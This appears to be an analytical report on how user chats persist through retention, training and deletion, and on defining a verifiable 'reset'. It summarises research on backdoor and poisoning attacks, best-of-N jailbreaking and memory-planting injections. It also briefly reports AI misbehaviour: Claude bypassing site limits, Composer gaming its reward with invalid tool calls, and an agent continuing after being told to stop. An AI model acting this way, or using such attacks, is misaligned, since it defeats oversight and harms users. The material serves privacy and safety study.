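*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the runs are independent, *ρ* is zero and the second factor is 1. With 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the 100 runs are about as informative as 17 independent ones.

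*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should keep test agents from leaving new traces on websites or finding old ones there, but the tests can no longer measure how well an agent handles the live web. The change also does not remove existing public traces, which a developer may later collect as training data.

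## What happens once conversations have been used for training?

The carriers described so far are outside the model, so whoever controls them can delete their contents. Training on a conversation changes the model's weights. No part of the weights corresponds to a single chat, because training adjusts the same numbers in response to every example. If the traveller deletes a chat after a provider has trained on it, the chat's effect on the model remains.

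### From a stored chat to a released model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the main stages as preparing the data, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training uses smaller sets of examples, ratings and scored attempts to turn that model into an assistant. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on the conversations of users who have not opted out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

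The provider first selects chats that its terms and the users' settings allow it to use, then filters them. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data, and Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality content. The provider then saves the remaining chats in a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data for a training run.

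Suppose the traveller has allowed training, and the provider takes a snapshot ten days after her chat:

| Day | Event | Where the chat or its influence remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She asks about hotels near the clinic | Chat history |
| 10 | The provider takes the snapshot and starts training | Chat history, snapshot, weights in training |
| 20 | She deletes the chat | Back-end storage for up to 30 days, snapshot, weights in training |
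| 50 | The 30 days end | Weights in training, perhaps the snapshot |
| 90 | The provider releases the model | Released weights, perhaps the snapshot |

Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but the chat stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. If the run had not started by day 20, the provider could still have removed the chat from the snapshot.

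To do that, the provider has to find the traveller's chat. Separating chats from users' accounts, as OpenAI does with some of them, protects her from someone who reads the training data, but it can also leave the provider unable to tell which chat was hers.

### Who trains on what

The traveller's app reaches the model through an API, so the provider would not normally train on her message. OpenAI has excluded API data from training by default since 1 March 2023. If she typed the same message into a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI could train on it unless she had opted out.

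The table combines these pages with OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's pages on its training data and on business chats.

| Provider | Personal accounts | Business use | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains by default; opting out covers new conversations only | No training by default on business plans or the API | Deleted within 30 days of the user's request, except chats already separated from the account |
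| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it | Commercial plans and the API are outside these consumer terms | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Google Gemini | Trains while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Work and school accounts may have different terms | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Meta AI | Trains on interactions on a rolling basis | May use messages from chats in which a business uses Meta's AI | No period stated |

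Google keeps reviewed chats for the full retention period even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Meta's rules for personal accounts have depended on location. *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (Axios, 2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although Meta said it would not use deleted content for future training.

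Clicking a feedback button can override a user's choice not to share chats. If someone who has opted out rates a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If a Gemini user with "Keep Activity" off submits feedback, Google receives the user's chats from the last 24 hours. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years. Anthropic keeps feedback data for five years.

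### Models retrained within hours

Some products now retrain so often that one user's session can affect the model other users get a few hours later. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

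Their simplified reward shows how a user's action changes the weights. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions that users would accept more than a quarter of the time. Each acceptance or rejection slightly changes what other programmers see later.

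Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens from user interactions into reward signals, updates all the weights, tests the result for serious regressions and releases it. At that pace, Cursor could release about 96 versions in the 20 days between the traveller's chat and her deletion of it.

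The size of each batch limits the influence of any one session, but a flaw in how Cursor collects the data can affect every user. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Rapid retraining also makes repeated tests harder to compare. A researcher who runs Composer in the morning and again in the evening may be testing two sets of weights under one product name, even if every container and cache was empty. The declared state therefore has to include the exact checkpoint.

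### Can a model repeat one conversation?

Memorisation means that a model can reproduce part of its training data. Under the definition used in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), a string is *k*-eidetic memorised if somebody can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. Low values of *k* matter most for privacy. The traveller's message would normally appear in only one training example, so *k* would be 1.

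*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested how repetition and timing affect memorisation by training matched models with and without inserted passages, biographies, chats and test questions. Individual items were repeated up to 256 times. The main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training collection, so a password that appeared once was less likely to be memorised in the larger collection. Models could also forget text that did not appear again later in training.

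Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training. Further training on user conversations instead adds them after pre-training, when less new data follows. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. In the team's initial experiments, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the personas of the people in those chats.

Post-training data can reappear in a model's output. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then generated questions and answers, some of them nearly identical to its post-training examples. Comparing embeddings revealed at least ten times as much repeated material as comparing exact wording. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice mathematics problem and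 its solution but changed the incorrect options. The match scored 0.986 using embeddings and 0.699 using a spelling-based comparison.

The larger count is useful to a company worried about competitors copying its training examples. It is less informative about private chats, where a changed date or clinic name could make the output harmless. The method also requires control over the markers around a prompt, which closed services do not normally allow.

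### How few examples can change behaviour?

A conversation can also affect a model even if the model never repeats it word for word. The clearest evidence comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers add training examples to change a model's behaviour. In many of these experiments, the researchers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

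Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text. They added poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor that would make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

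The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened one backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that step. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with a backdoor meant to make an agent run a harmful command, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. With a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. With a rare-string trigger, the largest model's rate was only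 10.5%. Success was low after pre-training and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught the models the format of a conversation, so a test before fine-tuning could have missed most of the effect.

Post-training can remove more of a broader bias. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments that used public discussions to make models favour particular answers. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The opposite trends in the two experiments suggest that results for one kind of influence don't apply to another. For general damage to quality, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the damage grows with the poisoned share of the data.

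Ordinary users may be able to poison a model through feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, a 7-billion-parameter model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, up from 34% without poisoning. False facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers, reaching only 16% of them even when half of a 10,000-example dataset was poisoned. The attack worked better on code. When 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned, 60% of open-ended solutions contained insecure patterns.

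Adding clean data may not fix the problem. *LLM Hypnosis* found that it helped little, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that in experiments with small open models, diluting poisoned fine-tuning data could strengthen its effect.

This evidence does not show that one ordinary chat will noticeably change a large model. The attacks used at least a hundred examples, all pushing the model in the same direction. A user with many accounts, or a group of users with the same goal, could supply that many.

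### What it means to unlearn something

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. Write *A* for the training procedure, *D* for the data and *x* for the chat to remove. An unlearning procedure *U* is exact if:

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *x*)

The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different weights. Retraining from the start without *x* satisfies the definition, but takes an enormous amount of computation for a large model.

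Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set *T* of possible models, it requires:

P(*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) ∈ *T*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*A*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *T*) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ allows a small extra probability beyond that limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of models can be more than about 11% more likely than under full retraining. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. These guarantees are properties of the procedure, so nobody can establish them by asking one finished model whether it remembers the clinic.

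Both definitions cover only *x*, so neither requires removing a similar message from another chat or artificial training examples that a model produced after learning from *x*. Barbero and colleagues note that training a model on another model's outputs can indirectly pass on the other model's training data. An operator who wants to remove all of this needs lineage for the training data as well.

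### Retraining one shard

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. If the traveller's chat is in one of 20 equal shards, removing it means retraining one model on 5% of the data. Saving checkpoints within each shard can reduce the computation further.

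The saving shrinks when many people delete data. With *N* shards and *m* deletions spread at random, the expected share of shards that need retraining is:

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*m*

For 20 shards and 50 deletions, this is about 92%. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for a language model, and the operator has to run all 20 to produce an answer. It might be more practical to train one base model without user conversations and use shards only for smaller add-on models. The provider would still need to know which shard held each person's chats.

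### Does unlearned material come back?

Most unlearning methods for large language models adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. They don't prove any value of ε, and the information can remain in the weights. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general ability retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. An operator who quantises a model to reduce running costs could therefore restore deleted material.

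Further training can have the same effect. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. The models' outputs became similar to those of the one they imitated, yet a little fine-tuning restored the old ability. Training a new model from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs left much less to recover, but takes far more computation than slightly adjusting an existing model. Anyone testing an unlearned model should therefore test it again after compression and after some further training.

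### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A provider can also return to weights saved before the unwanted data arrived. A checkpoint from before day 10 contains nothing from the traveller's chat, so restoring it avoids the uncertainty of adjusting the current weights. The operator then has to clear cached vectors computed with the withdrawn weights.

The rollback also discards everything else the model has learned since the checkpoint, including useful feedback from other users and fixes for unsafe behaviour. If the provider has kept the data, it can recover these by repeating the later training without the chat. This can amount to exact unlearning if the procedure is otherwise the same, and the provider doesn't have to repeat the training before the checkpoint.

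With live retraining, data collected after a planted behaviour enters the model may also be affected. Cursor trains Composer mainly on interactions with the current or a very recent checkpoint. If the behaviour entered the model on Monday, Tuesday's users reacted to answers from the altered model. Deleting Monday's examples but training on Tuesday's again could bring back part of the behaviour, so the operator may have to discard both days' data and collect new interactions with the restored model.

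Finally, a rollback changes only the copies the provider runs. If the provider released the weights for download on day 90, other people can keep using the version trained on the traveller's chat.

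## What exactly should a clean slate guarantee?

Someone who asks for a clean slate usually wants the system to behave as if an earlier interaction had never happened. That wish is too vague to test or write into a contract, and treating it as simple deletion leads to mistakes. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) describe "Isn't it just deletion?" as the computing community's standard reaction to the European right to have personal data erased. They count one penalty every nine days for violating that right, and take this as a sign that organisations still oversimplify it.

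### Rules for shared computers

Designers of shared computers faced a simpler version of this problem. Between about 1969 and 1973, security testers found that these machines typically did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*. The next user to receive that memory could read whatever was left in it, and could keep requesting more memory to search for something interesting.

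The US Department of Defense (1985) addressed this with an "object reuse" rule in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. When a system gives storage to a new user, that user must not have access to any information left there by an earlier user's actions, "including encrypted representations of information".

The rule prevents the next user from reading the previous user's data, but it does not require the system to erase that data at once. A system may clear storage when the first user releases it or when the next user receives it. It may also leave the old contents in place and stop the new user from reading anything they have not written. If it waits to clear storage until the next user receives it, it has to guard the unused storage until then. Two of the guide's warnings also apply to language model services. Designers often forget to clear components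 that are new to a product, and a cache may still return part of a file just after its owner has deleted it.

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, separates several requirements that people often combine under "reset". Residual information protection makes the old contents of storage unavailable when the storage is reassigned. Information retention control requires the system to delete every copy of listed data, online or offline, once listed operations no longer need it. Rollback undoes operations, within a stated limit, to return to an earlier state. The standard also lets whoever writes the requirements cap the capacity of a hidden channel instead of demanding that none exist, which is a precedent for a reset guarantee that states a tolerance.

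These requirements are about stored objects, so it takes some interpretation to apply them to a summary that a model wrote from a deleted chat. A requirement on behaviour avoids that problem.

### From storage to behaviour

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the absence of influence directly. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from a system's users, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. The group does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*:

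out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*), *u*)

Here *out* is what *u* sees afterwards. The same idea applies to a set of commands. For example, if the commands for creating and changing a file do not interfere with *u*, and the file is missing at the start, *u* will always see it as missing, whatever anyone does with those commands.

Goguen and Meseguer named this property noninterference, and it does not depend on any particular mechanism. *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, contrasts it with an earlier security model that described how to block illegal flows of information but did not define what it means for there to be none. A delete button is also a mechanism, and providing one does not define what should be true after someone presses it.

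Noninterference needs two changes before it fits a reset. It rules out influence at any time, but a user who deletes a chat today may have wanted the assistant to use it yesterday. It also assumes that the same commands always produce the same output, but a model's answers are partly random.

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) deals with both by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a person gives data to a company and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, that person never contacts the company. The company complies if its stored state after the deletion, together with everything other people have seen, has nearly the same distribution in both worlds. This test catches traces that a search for the deleted text would miss, such as a gap between stored files that reveals the size of the deleted one.

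Garg and colleagues wrote their definition for an honest company that wants to know whether its own procedures work. It gives outsiders no proof, because a dishonest company could always keep a secret copy.

### The definition

For a language model service, let *h* and *h*′ be any two histories from a stated class *H*, let *R* be the reset, and let *q* be an interaction from a permitted class *Q* that begins after it. Write Obs(*q* | *h*, *R*) for the distribution of what a chosen observer sees if the service goes through *h*, then *R*, then *q*. The reset gives a clean slate with tolerance *e* if:

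*d*(Obs(*q* | *h*, *R*), Obs(*q* | *h*′, *R*)) ≤ *e* for all *h*, *h*′ in *H* and all *q* in *Q*

The distance *d* measures how easily the observer could tell the two histories apart. For the traveller, *h* might contain her chat about the clinic and *h*′ a chat about museums. The interaction *q* might be twenty questions that somebody types into her account next week, each of which may depend on earlier answers. If *d* is small, the answers will hardly help that person work out which chat took place.

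The choice of *H* determines which histories the reset has to work for. An operator could include only ordinary conversations, or also conversations in which an attacker plants instructions. If *H* includes histories in which the provider trained the model on the chat, a reset that doesn't change the weights will probably fail.

Carriers matter because a reset covers only some of them. Suppose the travel app clears its memories and caches but keeps the traveller's loyalty points, which the assistant can look up. Its answers about the points then still depend on her history. The operator can reset the points too, or declare that they survive the reset and compare only histories that leave the same number of points. A carrier whose contents never reach the observer, such as a log that only the security team can read, can stay as it is.

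Some carriers belong to other companies. Garg and colleagues describe a small storage company that keeps its customers' files on a larger company's servers and forwards each deletion request. The small company can promise that no trace will remain in either system, provided the larger company deletes what it should. The travel app could make the same kind of conditional promise about its model provider.

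The observer's access also changes what the reset has to remove.

| Observer | What they can see | What could reveal the traveller's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who later opens her account | Answers and actions | Hotel suggestions near the clinic |
| Another customer who times responses | Delays | A fast reply to a prompt that begins like hers |
| An intruder who copies the disk | Files, indexes, unused space | Deleted text or its embedding |

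*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for the guarantee to cover stored state as well as future answers. A company could behave perfectly after a deletion and still publish its stored state years later, so the paper's definition of deletion restricts the state itself.

How often the observer can look also matters. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a service starts with a secret random string of bits and flips some of them according to each message it receives. The string depends on every message but is equally random whatever the messages were, so the service can ignore deletion requests and still comply. But an intruder with copies of the string from just before and just after the traveller's message could read the message by comparing them.

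Finally, the definition needs deadlines. A deleted chat can disappear from the user's history weeks before it leaves back-end storage, so the operator needs to state separately when the chat will stop affecting later answers and when it will be erased from storage. The Common Criteria's retention requirement blocks all access to the data between its release and its deletion.

Unfinished work can undo a reset that seemed complete, as with the delayed writes described earlier. Garg and colleagues' model does not cover such races because it assumes that programs run one at a time. The operator therefore has to wait for pending writes to finish, or treat the queue as another carrier and clear it.

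### How much difference to tolerate

The distance *d* is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions *P* and *P*′ assign to the same event *A*:

*d*(*P*, *P*′) = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *P*′(*A*)|

Suppose *h* and *h*′ are equally likely, and the observer has to guess which one happened. The best strategy is to choose an event *A* that is more likely after *h*, and guess *h* whenever it occurs. The chance of being right is:

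½ *P*(*A*) + ½ (1 − *P*′(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*P*(*A*) − *P*′(*A*)) ≤ (1 + *e*)/2

With *e* = 0.01, the best guess is right at most 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

Small differences add up if the observer can try repeatedly. For *n* independent probes, each with a distance of at most *e*, the simple bound on the total distance is *ne*. With 100 probes and *e* = 0.01, this equals 1, the largest possible distance, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A sharper bound is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, or about 0.63 here, which means the observer's best guess could be correct up to 82% of the time.

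How close an observer gets to that figure depends on the kind of leak. Suppose each question has a 1% chance of making the assistant mention the clinic, which it would never do without the old chat. After 100 questions, the chance of at least one mention is 63%. If the old chat instead raises the chance of recommending a certain hotel from 50% to 51%, the distance per question is also 0.01. But after 100 questions, the observer's best guess is right only about 54% of the time.

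An operator can avoid this addition by applying *e* to the whole interaction. If *q* can contain up to 100 questions, *e* = 0.01 applies to all of them together. By the simple bound, keeping each question's distance below 0.0001 would be enough to meet this limit.

Even then, *e* = 0.01 may be far too loose for privacy. It permits a reset that works perfectly 99 times in 100 and does nothing the other time. If a million people each used it once, about 10,000 chats would remain. Garg and colleagues require the distance to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as a security setting, such as key length, increases.

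Cohen and colleagues instead use the limit ε and the extra allowance δ from the definition of approximate unlearning. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, an observer's best guess could be right about 52.5% of the time, which is worse than 50.5%. But a full disclosure that could never happen without the chat would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of happening after each reset, so the traveller would probably prefer this guarantee.

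Researchers can often accept the simpler measure. If a test score lies between 0 and 1, a distance of *e* limits the effect of earlier runs on the expected score to at most *e*. A distance of 0.01 therefore allows a shift of at most one percentage point.

### Four promises

Operators use the word "reset" for at least four promises, which require different comparisons.

| Promise | What the operator compares | Who might need it |
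|---|---|---|
| Bytes erased | The named storage before and after deletion | A user worried about a stolen disk |
| One item forgotten | Behaviour after the deletion, and after the same history without the item | A user who wants to keep other memories |
| Sessions independent | Behaviour in one session after different earlier sessions | A researcher repeating a test |
| Return to a known good state | Behaviour after the reset, and from a trusted starting point | A team recovering from an attack |

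Forgetting one item *x* has its own formula, in which *R*ₓ is the deletion of that item:

*d*(Obs(*q* | *h*, *R*ₓ), Obs(*q* | *h* without *x*)) ≤ *e*

Wiping the assistant's whole memory could satisfy the main definition with *e* = 0, because every history would leave the same empty store. It would fail this definition, because the traveller's preference for quiet hotels should remain. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) applies the same test to agents by comparing them with twins that never received the item to be forgotten. One method removed every visible copy of the item but also removed material that the twin had kept.

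Sessions can be independent even if nobody deletes anything. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) proposed proving that a shared computer appears to each user exactly like a private machine. A test service could meet this standard and still keep every old run on disk by giving each run its own storage and cache keys.

Erasing a record does not guarantee clean behaviour. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing two worlds. In one, an agent received a made-up secret, and the system summarised its records and then deleted the original. In the other, the control, a neutral message replaced the secret. The system verified that the original record was gone, yet a single question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in about two thirds of cases. This never happened in the control world. The distance between the worlds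 was therefore at least about 0.67, enough for an observer to guess which world they were seeing correctly about 83% of the time.

The summaries in that test repeated the original text word for word, so the high rate is unsurprising. In another test, memory held only the parts of each secret, in separate records. The rule for joining them was public. Three models still rebuilt 62% to 99% of the secrets exactly, although searching the memory for a complete secret would have found nothing.

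Measuring behaviour can undercount recovered secrets. Saleh and colleagues found that the scoring program could record a failure when the model had printed the right secret in a format the program did not recognise. Anyone who estimates *d* this way should keep the raw replies.

A system can also behave as if it had been reset while still storing the old data. Ohrimenko's definition of deletion, for example, allows a message and the replies derived from it to stay on disk, as long as none of them enters a prompt again.

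A promise about storage would also cover behaviour if it guaranteed that the system's entire state has nearly the same distribution after *h* as after *h*′. Future answers depend only on that state, the new requests and fresh randomness, so for the same requests, the distributions of answers can't differ by more than the distributions of states do. Erasing one record is a much weaker guarantee, because the rest of the state may still differ.

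### Hard cases

A reset can fail even when the average distance is small. Suppose a planted note changes only the assistant's answers about hotels in Lyon, and one request in a thousand is about these hotels. Averaged over all requests, the distance is at most 0.001, and somebody who tested 100 random requests would miss the note about 90% of the time. But the distance could be 1 for a request about Lyon hotels, and the reset fails because the definition covers every permitted *q*. Many of the planted memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tested similarly had little effect until the user raised a related topic.

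Testing can show that a system fails this strict guarantee but not that it meets it, because no finite set of test questions can confirm that every possible question is safe. The later discussion of outside tests covers how many questions are worth asking.

A reset can also satisfy the definition perfectly and still leave the attacker in control. Suppose a security team restores an agent from a saved image that already contained the planted note. The restore erases everything that happened after the team saved the image, so *d* is zero if *H* covers only that period. But the restored agent still contains the note.

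The team could extend *H* back to before the attack. Histories with and without the attack would then produce different images, and the reset would correctly fail. Otherwise the team needs a separate reason to trust the image. The Common Criteria's rollback requirement does not provide one, since it requires only a return to a "previous known state".

If the traveller mentions the clinic again after the reset, the assistant may use the information without breaking the promise. The definition compares the same *q* after both histories, so her new message appears in both cases.

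It is harder to decide what should happen if she repeated the fact before the reset. Garg and colleagues describe a service that computes a secret pseudonym from each user's real identity. A user registers, receives a pseudonym, opens a second account under it and then deletes the first account. The second account still encodes the user's identity, but the service cannot tell that the two accounts are connected. Garg and colleagues excuse the service unless the user also asks it to delete the second account.

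Cohen and colleagues take a similar view of copies made by other people. If Bob reposts Alice's message on a public bulletin board, the board can delete Alice's data properly and still show Bob's post. A promise to forget one item should therefore specify whether it covers other messages that repeat or imply that item, and whose messages it covers.

A reset can reveal information about what it removed. If an app deletes 100 records a second and the user can see when it finishes, a five-second reset suggests about 500 records, even if the app behaves the same afterwards regardless of what was deleted. The definition of a clean slate therefore has to cover what an observer can see during the reset, including how long it takes. If no permitted history takes more than a minute to clear, the app could hide how long the deletion took by always reporting completion after exactly one minute.

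Ding and colleagues also count the pattern of deletions as a possible leak. Garg and colleagues leave side channels such as memory allocation and scheduling outside their model. They also suggest a weaker definition that lets a company remember that it deleted something, but not what it deleted. That would suit an operator that has to keep a list of deletion requests.

### Is this too strict for an assistant?

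Complete independence from the past may seem impossible or undesirable. Customers share hardware, so one person's requests can slightly delay another's. And people turn on an assistant's memory because they want earlier conversations to affect later ones.

Cohen and colleagues raise a similar objection to Garg and colleagues' definition, which requires that nobody else be able to tell whether a person ever used the service, even before that person asks for deletion. A public bulletin board can't meet this requirement, because its purpose is to show people's posts to others.

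Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets a company use and share a person's data freely until that person asks for its deletion. After that, the messages the company received from everyone else must be enough to explain its state, even if some of those people were responding to the deleted data. The company may also not need to update statistics after a deletion if it computed them with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the result.

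An operator can also limit the promise to certain effects. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) applies noninterference to an attack in which a malicious email plants a memory in one session and the agent leaks data in another. When the agent saves a memory, it receives a permanent label showing whether it came from an untrusted source. The paper proves that an agent that has retrieved a memory labeled untrusted cannot successfully call any of a specified set of tools. This guarantee is much narrower than a clean slate, since the memory could still change the wording of an answer. But it blocks the attack without erasing anything, and it holds for all four memory systems in the benchmark.

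Narrower versions of the main definition could serve the three purposes of a reset as follows. The times and tolerances are only examples.

| | Traveller deletes a chat | Team recovers from an attack | Researcher repeats a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories | With and without the chat | With and without the planted text | Any earlier test runs |
| Observer | An intruder who copies the operator's disks once | Anyone who uses the agent | The next run and its scorer |
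| Observations | All stored data | Answers and tool calls | Files, retrieved text, timing, score |
| Deadline | 30 days after the request | Before the agent restarts | Before the next run |
| Tolerance | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.000001 | *e* = 0.001 for any 1,000 requests | *e* = 0.01 for a whole run |
| Outside the promise | Copies other people made | Emails the agent already sent | Changes to public websites |

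An operator can define a promise so narrowly that it protects almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that lets a company keep any information that other people have already seen. Under that definition, a bulletin board that sends each new post to its members could keep a member's post forever, even after the member deletes it.

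## What must a reset leave in place?

Some records that users would like to erase are the only evidence of misuse. In 2026, Anthropic and some of its largest customers disagreed over who should keep these records and for how long. Anthropic and OpenAI then both announced new ways to monitor their models without holding readable copies of customers' text.

### Misuse that shows only across requests

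In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A monitor that checks each request separately finds only isolated refusals, which ordinary users also trigger by accident. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this attack, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, among the reasons to store requests and analyse them together.

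A provider could catch best-of-N attacks by counting each account's refusals, without keeping any text. But counting refusals doesn't work when no single request looks suspicious. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. To connect the two, the monitor needs the text or at least a record of what each conversation was about.

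Misbehaviour by agents can be just as hard to spot. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Each action may look normal to a monitor that does not have that instruction.

Stored text also allows searches that nobody planned in advance. If Anthropic's test transcripts had expired after 30 days, its August search would have missed the January intrusion.

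### The 2026 dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It calls these "Covered Models", its term for models whose abilities create a higher risk if misused. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November (*Covered Models*).

The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention. To use a Covered Model, they had to turn retention on for a workspace, but could leave their other workspaces unchanged. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

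Many businesses objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The rule also hindered independent testing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

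In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

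Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, and alerts go to their own staff (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention.

Both systems were still new in November. By then, OpenAI's documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option that required customer-controlled storage, and referred to a technical white paper on it. Anthropic still described its system as rolling out in phases, and the temporary arrangement remained open.

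Even if the text is moved to the customer, the provider's software still has to read it to scan it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this objection to both plans. It adds that neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for judging a request unsafe.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In Gogia's view, zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. Anthropic's system does the same, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm using it has to staff the alert queue itself.

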